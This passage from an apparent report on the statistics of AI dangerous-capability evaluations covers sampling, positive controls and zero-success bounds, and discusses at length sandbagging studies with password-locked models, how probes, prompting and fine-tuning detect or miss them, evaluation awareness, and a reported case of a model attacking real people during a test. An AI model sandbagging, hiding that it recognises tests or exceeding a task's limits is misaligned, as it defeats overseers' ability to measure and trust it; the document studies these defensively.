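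An evaluator can combine search with a confidence statement in several ways. One is to use part of the budget for search, then test the most promising channels on fresh random tasks. Another is to favor promising inputs but record the probability of choosing each one, then use those probabilities to correct for the uneven selection. The evaluator can also treat a whole search as one trial and repeat it many times from the beginning.

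### Defining a population of conversations

Random sampling is harder with conversations because nobody can list them all. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by defining a procedure that generates conversations. The population is then every conversation the procedure could produce, each weighted by the probability of producing it.

The C3LLM framework starts from a list of 100 questions for each of 68 scenarios. Software links questions that are similar in meaning, but not near-duplicates, to form a network. A conversation is a sequence of questions from the list with no repeats. Even for five-question conversations, there are about nine billion possible sequences. A Markov process, which moves from one state to the next with set probabilities, picks each question based on the current one and those already used.

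Wang and colleagues used four versions of the procedure. The first draws questions from anywhere on the list. In the second, each question is linked to the one before. The third adds a restriction on the last question, and in the fourth, the next question depends on the model's reply. For each scenario and version, they generated 50 independent conversations, had another model judge the responses, and calculated a 95 percent confidence interval by the Clopper–Pearson method, which is exact for a count of successes.

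The fourth version shows how adaptive search can support a confidence statement. The questions within a conversation depend on the model's replies, but each conversation starts afresh and follows the same rule, so the 50 conversations are independent trials.

The results depended on which questions could come last. In the chemical and biological scenarios, the median interval for Mistral-Large, an older model, ran from 32 to 61 percent when the last question could be any on the list, and from 43 to 72 percent when it came from the restricted set. Both intervals are valid, but they describe different populations, and neither covers a user who asks a question that isn't on the list.

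C3LLM measures how often a model gives harmful responses, so a low rate may mean only that the model refuses. To measure a capability, an evaluator could keep the sampling design but use a helpful-only model and grade the answers for correctness. Each conversation would count as one trial, however many messages it contained.

### What overlap between channels saves

Testing many channels would take fewer trials if results in one were evidence about the others. Wu and colleagues worked out when this is possible. They call each population of inputs an environment, and ask how many trials it takes to estimate the success rate in all $m$ environments to within $\varepsilon$. They assume nothing about how the model's performance in one environment relates to its performance in another.

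If $m$ environments have no inputs in common, the number of trials needed to reach error $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $m/\varepsilon^2$. Doubling the number of environments therefore doubles the number of trials, and halving the error quadruples it. For example, we can't be certain of anything about a model's behavior in Welsh from trials in Hindi, so each language needs its own trials.

The environment where the model does best is the one that matters for safety, but Wu and colleagues prove that finding it is, in the worst case, no easier than measuring performance in every environment. Any environment could be the exceptional one, and the evaluator can't rule one out without testing it. This holds even if the evaluator uses earlier results to choose each input. The proof uses success rates near one half, where chance variation is greatest. Showing that rates are close to zero takes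 fewer trials per environment, but every environment still needs some.

Environments that share inputs can share trials. The evaluator draws all the trials from a single mixture $q$, then reweights the results for each environment. If an input is twice as common in environment $i$ as in the mixture, its result counts double in the estimate for $i$. Large weights make an estimate unstable, because a few results then dominate it. The chi-squared divergence measures how far an environment $p$ is from the mixture:

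$$\chi^2(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_z \frac{(p(z)-q(z))^2}{q(z)}$$

where the sum runs over all inputs $z$. The chi-squared radius is the divergence of the worst-served environment under the best possible mixture:

$$V = \min_q \max_i \chi^2(p_i\,\|\,q)$$

(Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, a value that some mixture may only approach.) With a failure probability of $\delta$, a number of trials proportional to

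$$\frac{(1+V)\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough for all the environments together.

For a small case, take four groups of users. Half of each group's requests are in English, and the other half are in the group's own language. To keep the sums short, treat each language as a single input. The best mixture gives English a probability of 1/3 and each of the four other languages 1/6. For any one group, the divergence is

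$$\frac{(\frac12-\frac13)^2}{\frac13} + \frac{(\frac12-\frac16)^2}{\frac16} + 3\times\frac{(0-\frac16)^2}{\frac16} = \frac1{12}+\frac23+\frac12 = 1.25$$

The first term is for English, the second for the group's own language and the third for the three languages it doesn't use. So $V$ is 1.25 and the factor $1+V$ is 2.25. The factor would be 1 if all four groups sent the same requests. If they had no language in common, the best mixture would give each group a quarter of the trials and the factor would be 4, so sharing English saves a little under half the trials.

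The 12 channels in the example don't overlap, because a typed prompt in Welsh is never also a prompt in Hindi or an image. An evaluator who wants a separate result for each channel therefore has to test all 12. Using a statistical model to pool results across channels doesn't remove this need, because the model assumes that the channels resemble one another, and an evaluator looking for one exceptional channel can't assume that.

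Wu and colleagues show that, even with plenty of overlap, the number of trials must rise with the logarithm of $m$ in some cases. They also prove that many natural sampling methods cannot avoid the dependence on $V$, provided that no environment puts too much weight on inputs that the mixture rarely includes. All these results assume that the evaluator knows every environment in advance.

### Channels that nobody listed

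An evaluator can estimate how much is missing from a list by looking at how many items have turned up only once. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953 and credited Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen mass, meaning the total probability of all the categories that haven't appeared yet, is

$$\hat M_0 = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations and $f_1$ the number of categories seen exactly once. Suppose a developer sorts 1,000 user sessions by the main channel each one used, and 20 channels appear in exactly one session. The estimate is that 2 percent of sessions go through channels that aren't on the list yet.

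Those 2 percent could be a single channel or hundreds of very rare ones. The difference matters because an evaluator could easily have found and tested a single channel that popular. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) puts an upper bound on the probability of the most common category that hasn't appeared. In its model, each observation can include several categories, as when someone types a question and then uploads a photograph.

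If there is a known list of $M$ possible categories, a simple bound that holds with confidence $1-\alpha$ is

$$\frac{\log(M/\alpha)}{n}$$

using the natural logarithm. For a list of 96 cells, 1,000 sessions and 95 percent confidence, this is $\log(1920)/1000$, or about 0.76 percent. Any cell that appeared in none of the sessions is then, with 95 percent confidence, one that people use in at most 0.76 percent of sessions. The length of the list makes little difference. With 10,000 possible channels, the bound would be 1.2 percent. Colombi and colleagues warn against simply replacing $M$ with the number of categories that happened not to appear, because choosing the number after seeing the data makes the stated confidence too high. They give a more careful way of using the data to tighten the bound.

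There is no fixed list of ways to put a task to a model, and without one, no useful bound can be set before looking at the data. Colombi and colleagues prove this, then construct a bound that uses the average number of categories per observation. If the 1,000 sessions used an average of 1.5 channels each, their formula gives about 0.83 percent, only slightly more than for the list of 96. The bound requires a finite true average, which is reasonable for channels, since no session uses infinitely many.

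Both methods assume that the observations are independent draws from the population of interest. Colombi and colleagues also assume that a category's chance of appearing is the same in every observation and that categories appear independently. Records of ordinary use don't meet these conditions when the claim is about misuse. People with harmful aims may be a tiny and unusual part of the records, they copy methods from each other, and the records can't include methods published after they were collected.

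Even with a small bound, a channel can still get a lot of use. On a service with a million sessions a day, a channel used in just under 0.83 percent of sessions would appear in about 8,000 of them. Both methods also estimate only how often people use a channel, not how often the model succeeds in it.

The bound is more useful for deciding how many people to consult. An evaluator could ask specialists to list, independently, every way they would put the task to a model. For the list of 96 cells, $\log(1920)/0.05$ is about 151, so with 95 percent confidence, 152 specialists would find every cell that more than 5 percent of such specialists would suggest. That is a large panel, and specialists who trained in the same laboratories or read the same papers may all overlook the same channel. Recruiting from several countries and professions would probably help more than adding people from the same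 group.

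## Checking that the test would have found the capability

Well-chosen inputs are of little use if the test can't detect the capability in a model that has it. *Learned but Not Expressed* (Shigemura, 2026) gives a harmless example. Shigemura asked three models for stories and practical advice, then looked for answers in which a miracle or an unexplained coincidence solved the problem. There were none in 300 answers, so the true rate was probably no higher than 1.2 percent. The count may be slightly too low, because Shigemura was the only judge and counted unclear cases as ordinary solutions. But when asked directly for examples of such solutions, the models gave them in 80 to 87 percent of attempts. An evaluator who treated the 300 answers as a test of ability would have wrongly concluded that the models couldn't produce such solutions.

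An evaluator can measure how often a test misses a capability by running the same test on a positive control, a model known to have the capability.

### What surveys of animal disease can teach evaluators

Vets face a similar problem when they want to show that a herd is free of an infection. They test only some of the animals, and the test misses some infections. Let $P$ be the prevalence, which is the share of infected animals that the vets want to be able to rule out, and let $S$ be the sensitivity, the chance that the test detects the infection in an infected animal. If the herd is large and healthy animals never test positive, a randomly chosen animal tests positive with probability $S \times P$. The chance that all $n$ tests come back negative even though the infection is there is

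$$(1 - S \times P)^n$$

Suppose the vets test 60 animals to rule out an infection in 5 percent of the herd. They would miss it 4.6 percent of the time with a perfect test, and 55 percent of the time with a test that detects only one infected animal in five.

In a capability test, the prevalence corresponds to the share of trials in which a capable model would succeed, and the sensitivity corresponds to the chance that the scoring detects a success. The evaluator doesn't have to measure them separately, because the control's recorded success rate is their product.

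That rate can differ greatly between channels. The table uses invented success rates for a control and assumes 25 trials per channel, as in the 12-channel design.

| Channel | Control's success rate | Chance that an equally capable model fails all 25 trials | Trials needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40% | 0.0003% | 6 |
| Another language | 15% | 1.7% | 19 |
| Cipher | 3% | 47% | 99 |

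Twenty-five failures in the second language are good evidence that the model is less capable than the control, but the same number in the cipher is almost no evidence, since a model as good as the control would fail all 25 trials about half the time. If the evaluator combined the two channels and reported 0 successes in 50 trials, readers couldn't tell that half of the trials provided almost no evidence.

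The control's success rate is an estimate. If the 15 percent came from 6 successes in 40 trials, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 30 percent. If the true rate is at the bottom of that range, an equally capable model would fail all 25 trials 23 percent of the time instead of 1.7 percent. Evaluators should therefore run the control more often than the model they are testing, especially in channels where it rarely succeeds.

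The control also shouldn't be much better at the task than the weakest model that would cause concern. A much stronger control may succeed in nearly every channel and make the test look more sensitive than it is for a model barely good enough to be dangerous.

If the control fails every trial in a channel, the evaluator has to repair the test or exclude that channel from the claim. The cause may be a bad translation or a grader that rejects correct answers, and a control exposes both. For example, a control would have caught the mistranslation in a phone task where translators rendered the "titles" of calendar events as job titles.

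A control is hardest to find when no existing model seems to have the capability. In that case, the evaluator can teach a copy of the model a harmless skill of similar difficulty, or plant invented facts in it, and see which channels reveal them. Lu and Koehn used false news stories in this way and found that a test in the wrong language could miss most of what a model had learned. But a harmless substitute may be easier or harder to elicit than the real capability, so this control gives only a rough estimate of the test's sensitivity.

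### Measuring how well a test discriminates

A test can also be too easy to pass. If models without the capability often succeed by guessing, or because the grader is generous, a failure says less about which kind of model the evaluator is testing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, therefore uses two rates. Kaur writes about tests for harmful output, but the method also works for capabilities. Let $q_1$ be the probability that one trial succeeds with a model that has the capability, and $q_0$ the probability that it succeeds with a model that doesn't. The evidence from one failed trial, in bits, is

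$$\kappa = \left|\log_2\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|$$

When $q_1$ is larger than $q_0$, each bit halves the odds that the model has the capability.

In Kaur's main example, a team of testers would succeed 90 percent of the time with a capable model and 10 percent of the time with an incapable one. If the team fails, the odds that the model has the capability fall by a factor of nine (0.9/0.1), or 3.17 bits. Someone who started with even odds would then put the probability at 10 percent. If each prompt on a fixed list had a success rate of 1 in 1,000 with a capable model and 1 in 2,000 with an incapable one, about 4,400 prompts would all have to fail to provide as much evidence.

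Success with capable models isn't enough to make a test useful. If the team would also succeed 85 percent of the time with an incapable model, five separate failures would provide only 2.92 bits, less than the single failure in the first case. If the two rates were equal, failures would provide no evidence. These rates are hypothetical, and each trial is one whole campaign by the team, however many messages it contains.

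The measure also makes channels easy to compare. If an incapable model never succeeds, 25 failures provide 5.9 bits in the second language above and 1.1 bits in the cipher.

According to Kaur, AI companies routinely build models that could serve as positive controls, but almost none publish how often their tests succeed on those models. The success rate for models without the capability, $q_0$, is harder to measure, because the evaluator needs a model that definitely lacks it. A small, old model may do, though it will probably also be worse at guessing and at following instructions. If the evaluator can only put an upper limit on $q_0$, using that limit gives a cautious estimate of the strength of the evidence.

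### Models with a hidden skill

An ordinary control model performs the task as well as it can, so its success rate doesn't show whether the test would find a capability in a model that is sandbagging. To study this, researchers train password-locked models, which do badly at a task unless the input contains a password. The researchers can use the password to confirm that the model still has the skill, but anyone who doesn't know it is very unlikely to try it. Greenblatt and colleagues used such models in 2024 to test whether elicitation could recover hidden capabilities.

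*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that UK AISI ran with other researchers. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. The red team had trained two of the models, Cedar and Oak, to imitate a much smaller model unless they received a password. To count as sandbagging, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test.

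Cedar did badly on a wide range of tasks unless the input began with a string of unusual tokens. Oak did badly only on computer security exercises, and its password was the indentation in the description of its software tools. Oak imitated the small model when the indentation was the usual four spaces and used its full ability when it was two. An evaluator who never changed the indentation could not have seen what Oak could do.

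The other three models had no hidden capabilities, but the red team made them look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was a copy of the small model with extra layers that only made it look bigger.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and inspect the models' internal workings. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and concluded that Cedar was the only one fit for release. In the second phase, it got another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It caught Cedar and cleared Maple but now missed Oak, so it classified two of the five correctly.

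Cedar was convincing because its mistakes resembled those of a real, weaker model. In one question, the model had to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones. Cedar correctly answered 11 when given the password, but without it counted the trombones as one instrument and answered 8, a mistake a small model might make. If the imitation were perfect, it would be provably impossible to detect from the answers alone.

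The blue team did better in an easier practice game. Prompting and reading transcripts mostly worked there, but the team missed one sandbagging model. The study had few models and only one blue team, so we can't estimate from it how often evaluators in general would be fooled. It does show that a careful team can work on a model for weeks and still misjudge it.

### Prompts, internal probes and noise

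Prompting worked poorly in the auditing game. It raised Oak's score on the security exercises by 8 percentage points, which made the blue team suspicious, but it also led the team to suspect harmless models.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, had much more success with prompts, but on an easier problem. They told Llama 3.3 70B to do badly on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Its accuracy fell from 58.6 to 15.6 percent. Adding a suffix about being in deployment to the prompt recovered 83 percent of the loss. A second instruction can probably counter the first more easily than it can undo behavior that comes from training.

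The questions had four options, so guessing would have scored about 25 percent. The score of 15.6 percent was therefore itself a sign that the model could identify many of the correct answers and was avoiding them. Evaluators should check for scores below chance, but a model that imitates a weaker one, as Cedar did, may not score below chance.

A probe is a simple formula that estimates some property, such as whether a model is being deceptive, from the numbers inside the model as it runs. In the auditing game, probes correctly indicated deception by a sandbagging model on many tasks, and following them would have given the blue team somewhat better results. But double negatives also triggered them, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. *White Box Control at UK AISI*, an update from the institute's researchers, reports that probes did worse on models trained to sandbag than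 on models that had only been told to.

Researchers can also try to change the model's behavior by adding a pattern to its internal numbers while it answers. When Nguyen and colleagues used patterns from their probes, they recovered less than 5 percent of the lost accuracy. Patterns for individual concepts, such as deception, recovered at most 25 percent of it, which would raise the score to about 26 percent, roughly what guessing would give. A pattern for Japanese emoticons was among the more effective, so part of the improvement may have come from making the model's answers more random.

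Adding random noise to the model is a cruder version of the same idea. Noise normally makes a model perform worse, but in a sandbagging model it may disrupt the sandbagging before it damages the skill, which raises the score. Nguyen and colleagues cite 2024 work by Tice and colleagues in which adding noise to the weights revealed capabilities in both prompted and password-locked models. Taylor and colleagues tried adding noise only after the game, when they already knew which models were locked. It looked promising, but they found no strong evidence that it would have let the blue team win.

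### Fine-tuning as a test across channels

Fine-tuning was the most effective method in the auditing game. After training on a single correct answer to a question from the test, both Cedar and Oak performed at full ability on that test. The blue team ran out of time to try fine-tuning on the security exercises, so it missed Oak in the second phase.

Fine-tuning worked even though the blue team didn't know the passwords. A prompt goes through one channel, but training changes the weights, which the model uses in every channel. If a capability appears only in a rare format, fine-tuning may bring it out in plain English without the evaluator having to guess the format. Fine-tuning is therefore an unusually good check when the list of channels may be incomplete.

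However, training the models on tests where they weren't sandbagging didn't recover their performance on the tests where they were. The evaluator therefore needs at least one correct example of the dangerous task, which may be hard to get if no available model can do the task and experts need days to write an example. In the game, the examples came from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1.

Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags to pursue its own goal, which might resist the training. Both locked models were also made from Llama 3.3 70B, so the results may not hold for other models. An evaluator can reduce this uncertainty with a positive control, by locking a known skill in a copy of the model under test and checking that fine-tuning recovers it.

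The main objection to fine-tuning is that it may teach the model a capability instead of revealing one. Baobab, which wasn't sandbagging, also improved on some tests after training. The amount of training data helps distinguish the two cases. One worked answer teaches little about how to solve dozens of other security exercises, so a large jump in score after one example suggests that the model already had the skill. If the score rises slowly over thousands of examples, the model is more likely to be learning. The evaluator can also train a model that lacks the capability on the same data. If that model improves just as much, the training is probably teaching the skill.

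Whether an evaluator should count abilities that a model could gain through further training depends on the claim. If anyone can download the weights, a user with enough money and expertise can teach the model new things, so the evaluator should count these as well as the abilities it already has. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security, to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. That version still did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. This is stronger evidence than a test without the extra training would have been, but it covers only users who are no better at training than OpenAI was with the methods and budget it used.

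When testing what a model can do as it stands, evaluators need to know whether training taught the model a capability or revealed one it already had. Relearning tests, which researchers use after trying to remove knowledge from a model, can distinguish the two. Suppose a developer has tried to remove 100 unrelated facts. The evaluator trains the model on 50 of them and then asks about the other 50. The model can't infer the second 50 from the first, so if it now knows them too, they must have still been in its weights. Comparing the model with one that never learned any of the facts shows how many correct answers to expect from guessing.

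The second half may also stay missing, which would be better evidence of removal than a failed prompt, but more training or different training material might still bring the facts back. Evaluators could use the same design for other capabilities that depend on stored facts, though it is less suitable for general skills like programming, where practice on some problems helps with others.

### What helpful-only models can and can't rule out

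Helpful-only models address the simpler case, in which an open refusal hides a capability. *White Box Control at UK AISI* reports that researchers searched past test runs for signs of sandbagging and found none, but did find "soft refusals". For example, a model might give a vague or incomplete answer, which a grader would record as a failed attempt. Taylor and colleagues warn that training against only explicit refusals may teach a model to underperform quietly instead. In their auditing game, training the models not to refuse was ineffective at removing sandbagging.

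A helpful-only model may also differ from the released model in other ways, because the two were trained differently. The evaluator should compare them on harmless tasks that need similar skills. If the helpful-only model is worse at ordinary chemistry, for example, its failures on dangerous chemistry don't show that the released model would fail too.

### When a model recognizes the test

Sandbagging is a greater concern if models can tell when they are being tested. By late 2026, the strongest models often suspected that they were. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own investigations found Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to be more aware of their situation than its other recent models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found that two models from other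 developers, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also recognize tests.

A model may suspect it is being tested without behaving any differently. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 tried to measure how often suspicion affected what the model did. According to cheema, the audit linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic said almost nothing about how large the effects were or in which direction they went.

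*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the effect of telling models about the test. peralice gave Anthropic's models a programming environment that tempted them to cheat. When the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice describes the findings as very tentative because the experiment took only a couple of days and the comparison used one environment.

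OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reported different results. It compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference. Giving them a purpose for the test made a large difference, and correct and incorrect purposes moved performance in opposite directions. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

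A capability test could go wrong in the same way without deliberate sandbagging. A model might mistake a hacking exercise for a test of whether it will refuse to hack, and hold back because it thinks refusing is the right answer. Evaluators can check for this by clearly stating the test's purpose in some trials and comparing the scores with those from the other trials.

All these experiments concern how models behave, and there is much less evidence about how evaluation awareness affects measured capabilities. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* distinguishes tests of behavior, where a model may act better than it normally would, from tests of dangerous capabilities, where it may do worse than it can. According to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of UK AISI's findings by the law firm CMS, the institute had found that models could sandbag when told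 to but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. This is mildly reassuring, but the auditing game showed that sandbagging can be very hard to detect, and the models have become much more capable since then.

Reading a model's reasoning may not settle the matter either. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes tests of an earlier Mythos model's internal workings, which showed that the model recognized when it was being tested and adjusted its behavior without mentioning this in its reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

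A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines negative results much more than positive ones. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's security tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned in reconstructions of the test that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating such behavior as important evidence anyway. The same applies even more clearly to capabilities, since a model that completes an attack has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the target. But if a model doesn't complete the attack, it may have been unable to, or it may have held back because it recognized the test.

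Running more trials doesn't remove this doubt. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a capable model would recognize the test and fail every trial on purpose. In the channel where the control succeeds 15 percent of the time, the chance of 25 failures from a capable model is then

$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.85^{25} \approx 0.115$$

or 11.5 percent instead of 1.7. With 1,000 trials, it would still be 10 percent. Kaur makes a similar point in more general terms. If the model settles on one strategy as soon as it recognizes a test, all the results depend on that single decision, and they can't provide as much evidence as independent trials would.

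The 10 percent is invented, and nobody knows the true figure for any current model. The evaluator can lower the true figure by making the test resemble ordinary use, by fine-tuning on a correct example, or by using several methods that a model would have to defeat in different ways. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the EU's Code of Practice calls for elicitation methods that minimize the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators, including by sandbagging. A positive control can show that these methods work on a model with a known hidden skill, but the evaluator still has to argue that the model under test would respond in the same way.

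## Calculating what zero successes show

Suppose a model fails all 300 trials in the 12-channel design, and a positive control succeeded often enough in every channel to make those failures meaningful. The model's true success rate could still be 1 in 1,000, but the evaluator can calculate how high that rate could be before 300 straight failures would be implausible.

### The upper bound and the rule of three

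If the trials are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all $n$ fail is $(1-p)^n$. For 300 trials, this chance is 22 percent if the true rate is 0.5 percent, and about one in five million if it is 5 percent. The upper bound is the rate at which the chance has fallen to a chosen level $\alpha$, usually 5 percent. Solving $(1-p)^n = \alpha$ for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

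With $n = 300$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound is 0.99 percent. An evaluator who always calculates bounds this way will set the bound below the true rate in at most 5 percent of tests.

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is about $3/n$ for large $n$. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to doctors' attention in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* One of their examples, retold in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002), was a record of 0 events in 167 patients, which is consistent with a risk of up to 1.8 percent. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), recommended that surgeons use the rule when there are more than 30 patients. For smaller numbers, Browne suggested $3/(n+1.7)$ in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems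 Comments and Replies*. For 25 trials, the simple rule gives 12.0 percent, Browne's version 11.2 and the exact formula 11.3.

All these bounds are one-sided, meaning the whole 5 percent chance of error is on the upper side. A two-sided interval puts 2.5 percent on each side, which raises the bound for 300 failures to 1.2 percent, the figure given earlier for Shigemura's 300 answers. Anyone comparing two reports should check which kind each one uses.

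### When there are a few successes

The same reasoning works if the model succeeds $k$ times. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the rate $p$ at which the chance of $k$ or fewer successes is exactly $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = \alpha$$

When $k = 0$, only the term $(1-p)^n$ is left, and the formula reduces to the one above. The table gives the 95 percent bounds.

| Successes | Bound after 25 trials | Bound after 300 trials |
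|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 17.6% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 23.1% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 28.2% | 2.6% |

One success in 300 trials can still support a claim about the average success rate, but not a claim that the rate is below 1 percent. Supporting that claim takes 473 trials if the test allows one success, and 628 if it allows two.

In Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's one-sided test, the true success rate counts as below the threshold if the p-value is at most 5 percent. The p-value is the chance that a model exactly at the threshold would have no more successes than were observed. At a threshold of 1 percent, it is 4.9 percent for 300 failures and no successes, which just passes, and 78 percent for 25 failures and no successes, which does not. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) describes the test and the Clopper–Pearson bound as two forms of the same calculation, so they always give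 the same result.

### The average and the worst channel

The 1.0 percent bound is for the average over 12 equally weighted channels. In any one channel the model has failed only 25 times, so the bound there is 11.3 percent.

The difference could hide a usable capability. If the model succeeds 10 percent of the time in Russian and never in any other channel, its average success rate is 0.83 percent, which is below the 1.0 percent bound. It would have a 7.2 percent chance of failing all 25 Russian trials. A user who knew to write in Russian would have a better than even chance of success within seven attempts.

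The average bound also depends on the weights. In the scheme that concentrated on suspected weak spots, the Russian channel counted for 30 percent of the average. With 25 failures in Russian, a success rate of 11.3 percent there can't be ruled out, so the average could be as high as 0.3 × 11.3, or 3.4 percent. The bound is more than three times as high, even though the 300 failures are the same.

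The every-channel claim at a threshold of 1 percent requires 299 failures in each channel, or 3,588 in all. That is almost 12 times as many trials as the claim about the average requires.

### When several tests need a correction

Running 12 tests, each with a 5 percent chance of error, may require a stricter standard. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\alpha$ by the number of tests. With 12 channels, it would raise the requirement from 299 trials per channel to 546.

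The every-channel claim doesn't need this correction. If the claim is wrong, at least one channel has a success rate of 1 percent or more, and that channel passes at most 5 percent of the time. The evaluator makes the claim only if every channel passes, so the chance of making a false claim is also at most 5 percent. Adding more channels can only lower that chance. Tests of this form are called intersection-union tests. *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests* (Berger and Hsu, 1996) discusses them for trials that check whether two versions of a drug behave alike in the body.

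However, a model can easily fail such a test by bad luck. A model with a true rate of 0.1 percent in every channel, a tenth of the threshold, would have only a 2.8 percent chance of completing all 3,588 trials without a success. Allowing up to two successes per channel would raise its chance of passing to 73 percent but require 7,536 trials.

A correction is necessary when the evaluator makes separate claims and wants all of them to be right. For example, an evaluator might test 12 channels and certify whichever ones pass. If the true rate in every channel were 1 percent, the chance of wrongly certifying at least one would be about 46 percent. If one channel has two successes in 25 trials and the other 11 have none, the evaluator can say without a correction that every channel is below 23.1 percent, but needs a correction to add that the other 11 are below 11.3 percent.

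When a report declares several capabilities absent, the chance of wrongly declaring at least one absent increases. For five independent tests, it could be as high as 23 percent. A Bonferroni correction would limit it to 5 percent, but would require 459 trials per capability instead of 299. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that this correction can be extremely conservative, especially when the same errors affect several tests.

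Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer the Simes correction as an alternative. With $m$ capabilities, it compares the smallest p-value with $\alpha/m$, the next smallest with $2\alpha/m$, and so on, up to $\alpha$ for the largest. This test is easier to pass, but in its basic form it shows only that at least one of the capabilities is absent.

### When the trials are not independent

The 300 trials might consist of 25 tasks, each put to the model in 12 ways. Like paraphrases of one question, the 12 versions of a task tend to fail together. Kaur describes the standard correction, called the design effect:

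$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of trials per task and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on the same task. With 12 trials per task and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 6.5. The 300 trials then count as about 46 independent ones, and the bound on the average rises from 1.0 to 6.3 percent.

This calculation is a shortcut. The design effect measures how correlation changes the variance of the results, whereas a bound after zero successes depends on the chance of getting no successes at all. Kaur also notes that an effective sample size is usually a fraction, and the Clopper–Pearson method needs a whole number of trials. Kaur therefore recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. If the average rate is $\mu$, the chance that all $m$ trials of one task fail is

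$$\prod_{j=0}^{m-1}\left(1-\frac{\mu(1-\rho)}{1-\rho+j\rho}\right)$$

When the correlation is 0.5, the factors are $1-\mu$, $1-\mu/2$, $1-\mu/3$, and so on, because each failure on a task makes another failure on that task more likely. Raising their product to the power of 25, for the 25 tasks, and setting the result equal to 0.05 gives the bound.

| Correlation | Bound from the design effect | Bound from the beta-binomial model |
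|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| 0.9 | 10.3% | 8.8% |
| 1 | 11.3% | 11.3% |

The beta-binomial model gives lower bounds here, but they depend on the shape of the beta distribution. If the AI model instead succeeded about half the time on a few tasks and never on the rest, a correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with an average success rate of 6.0 percent. An all-zero result also gives no information about the correlation, so the evaluator has to estimate it from a positive control or from easier tasks.

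The most cautious approach is to count tasks instead of trials. None of the 25 tasks produced a success, so with 95 percent confidence, the share of tasks that would produce any success in 12 trials is at most 11.3 percent. The average success rate can't be higher than that share, however correlated the trials on each task are. This bound still assumes that the 25 tasks are independent, which they might not be if someone wrote them all from the same template.

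Reusing tasks across channels weakens only the claim about the average. Each channel still has 25 different tasks, so its bound doesn't change, and an intersection-union test doesn't require the channels to be independent.

Published results don't always give enough detail for these calculations. Kaur discusses Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful answers to four of 328 prompts. Treating each prompt as a trial gives a 95 percent interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and didn't report how many were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per answer, which is what matters to users.

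### Stopping early or adding more trials

The calculations so far assume that the evaluator fixed the number of trials in advance. An evaluator who plans 299 trials and sees one success may be tempted to continue to 473, and after a second success to 628. Each total is correct for a test planned that way from the start, but an evaluator who moves from one to the next as successes come in would wrongly clear a model with a true rate of 1 percent in 9.3 percent of tests. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) write in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who continuously checks an ordinary p-value is certain to get a false finding eventually.

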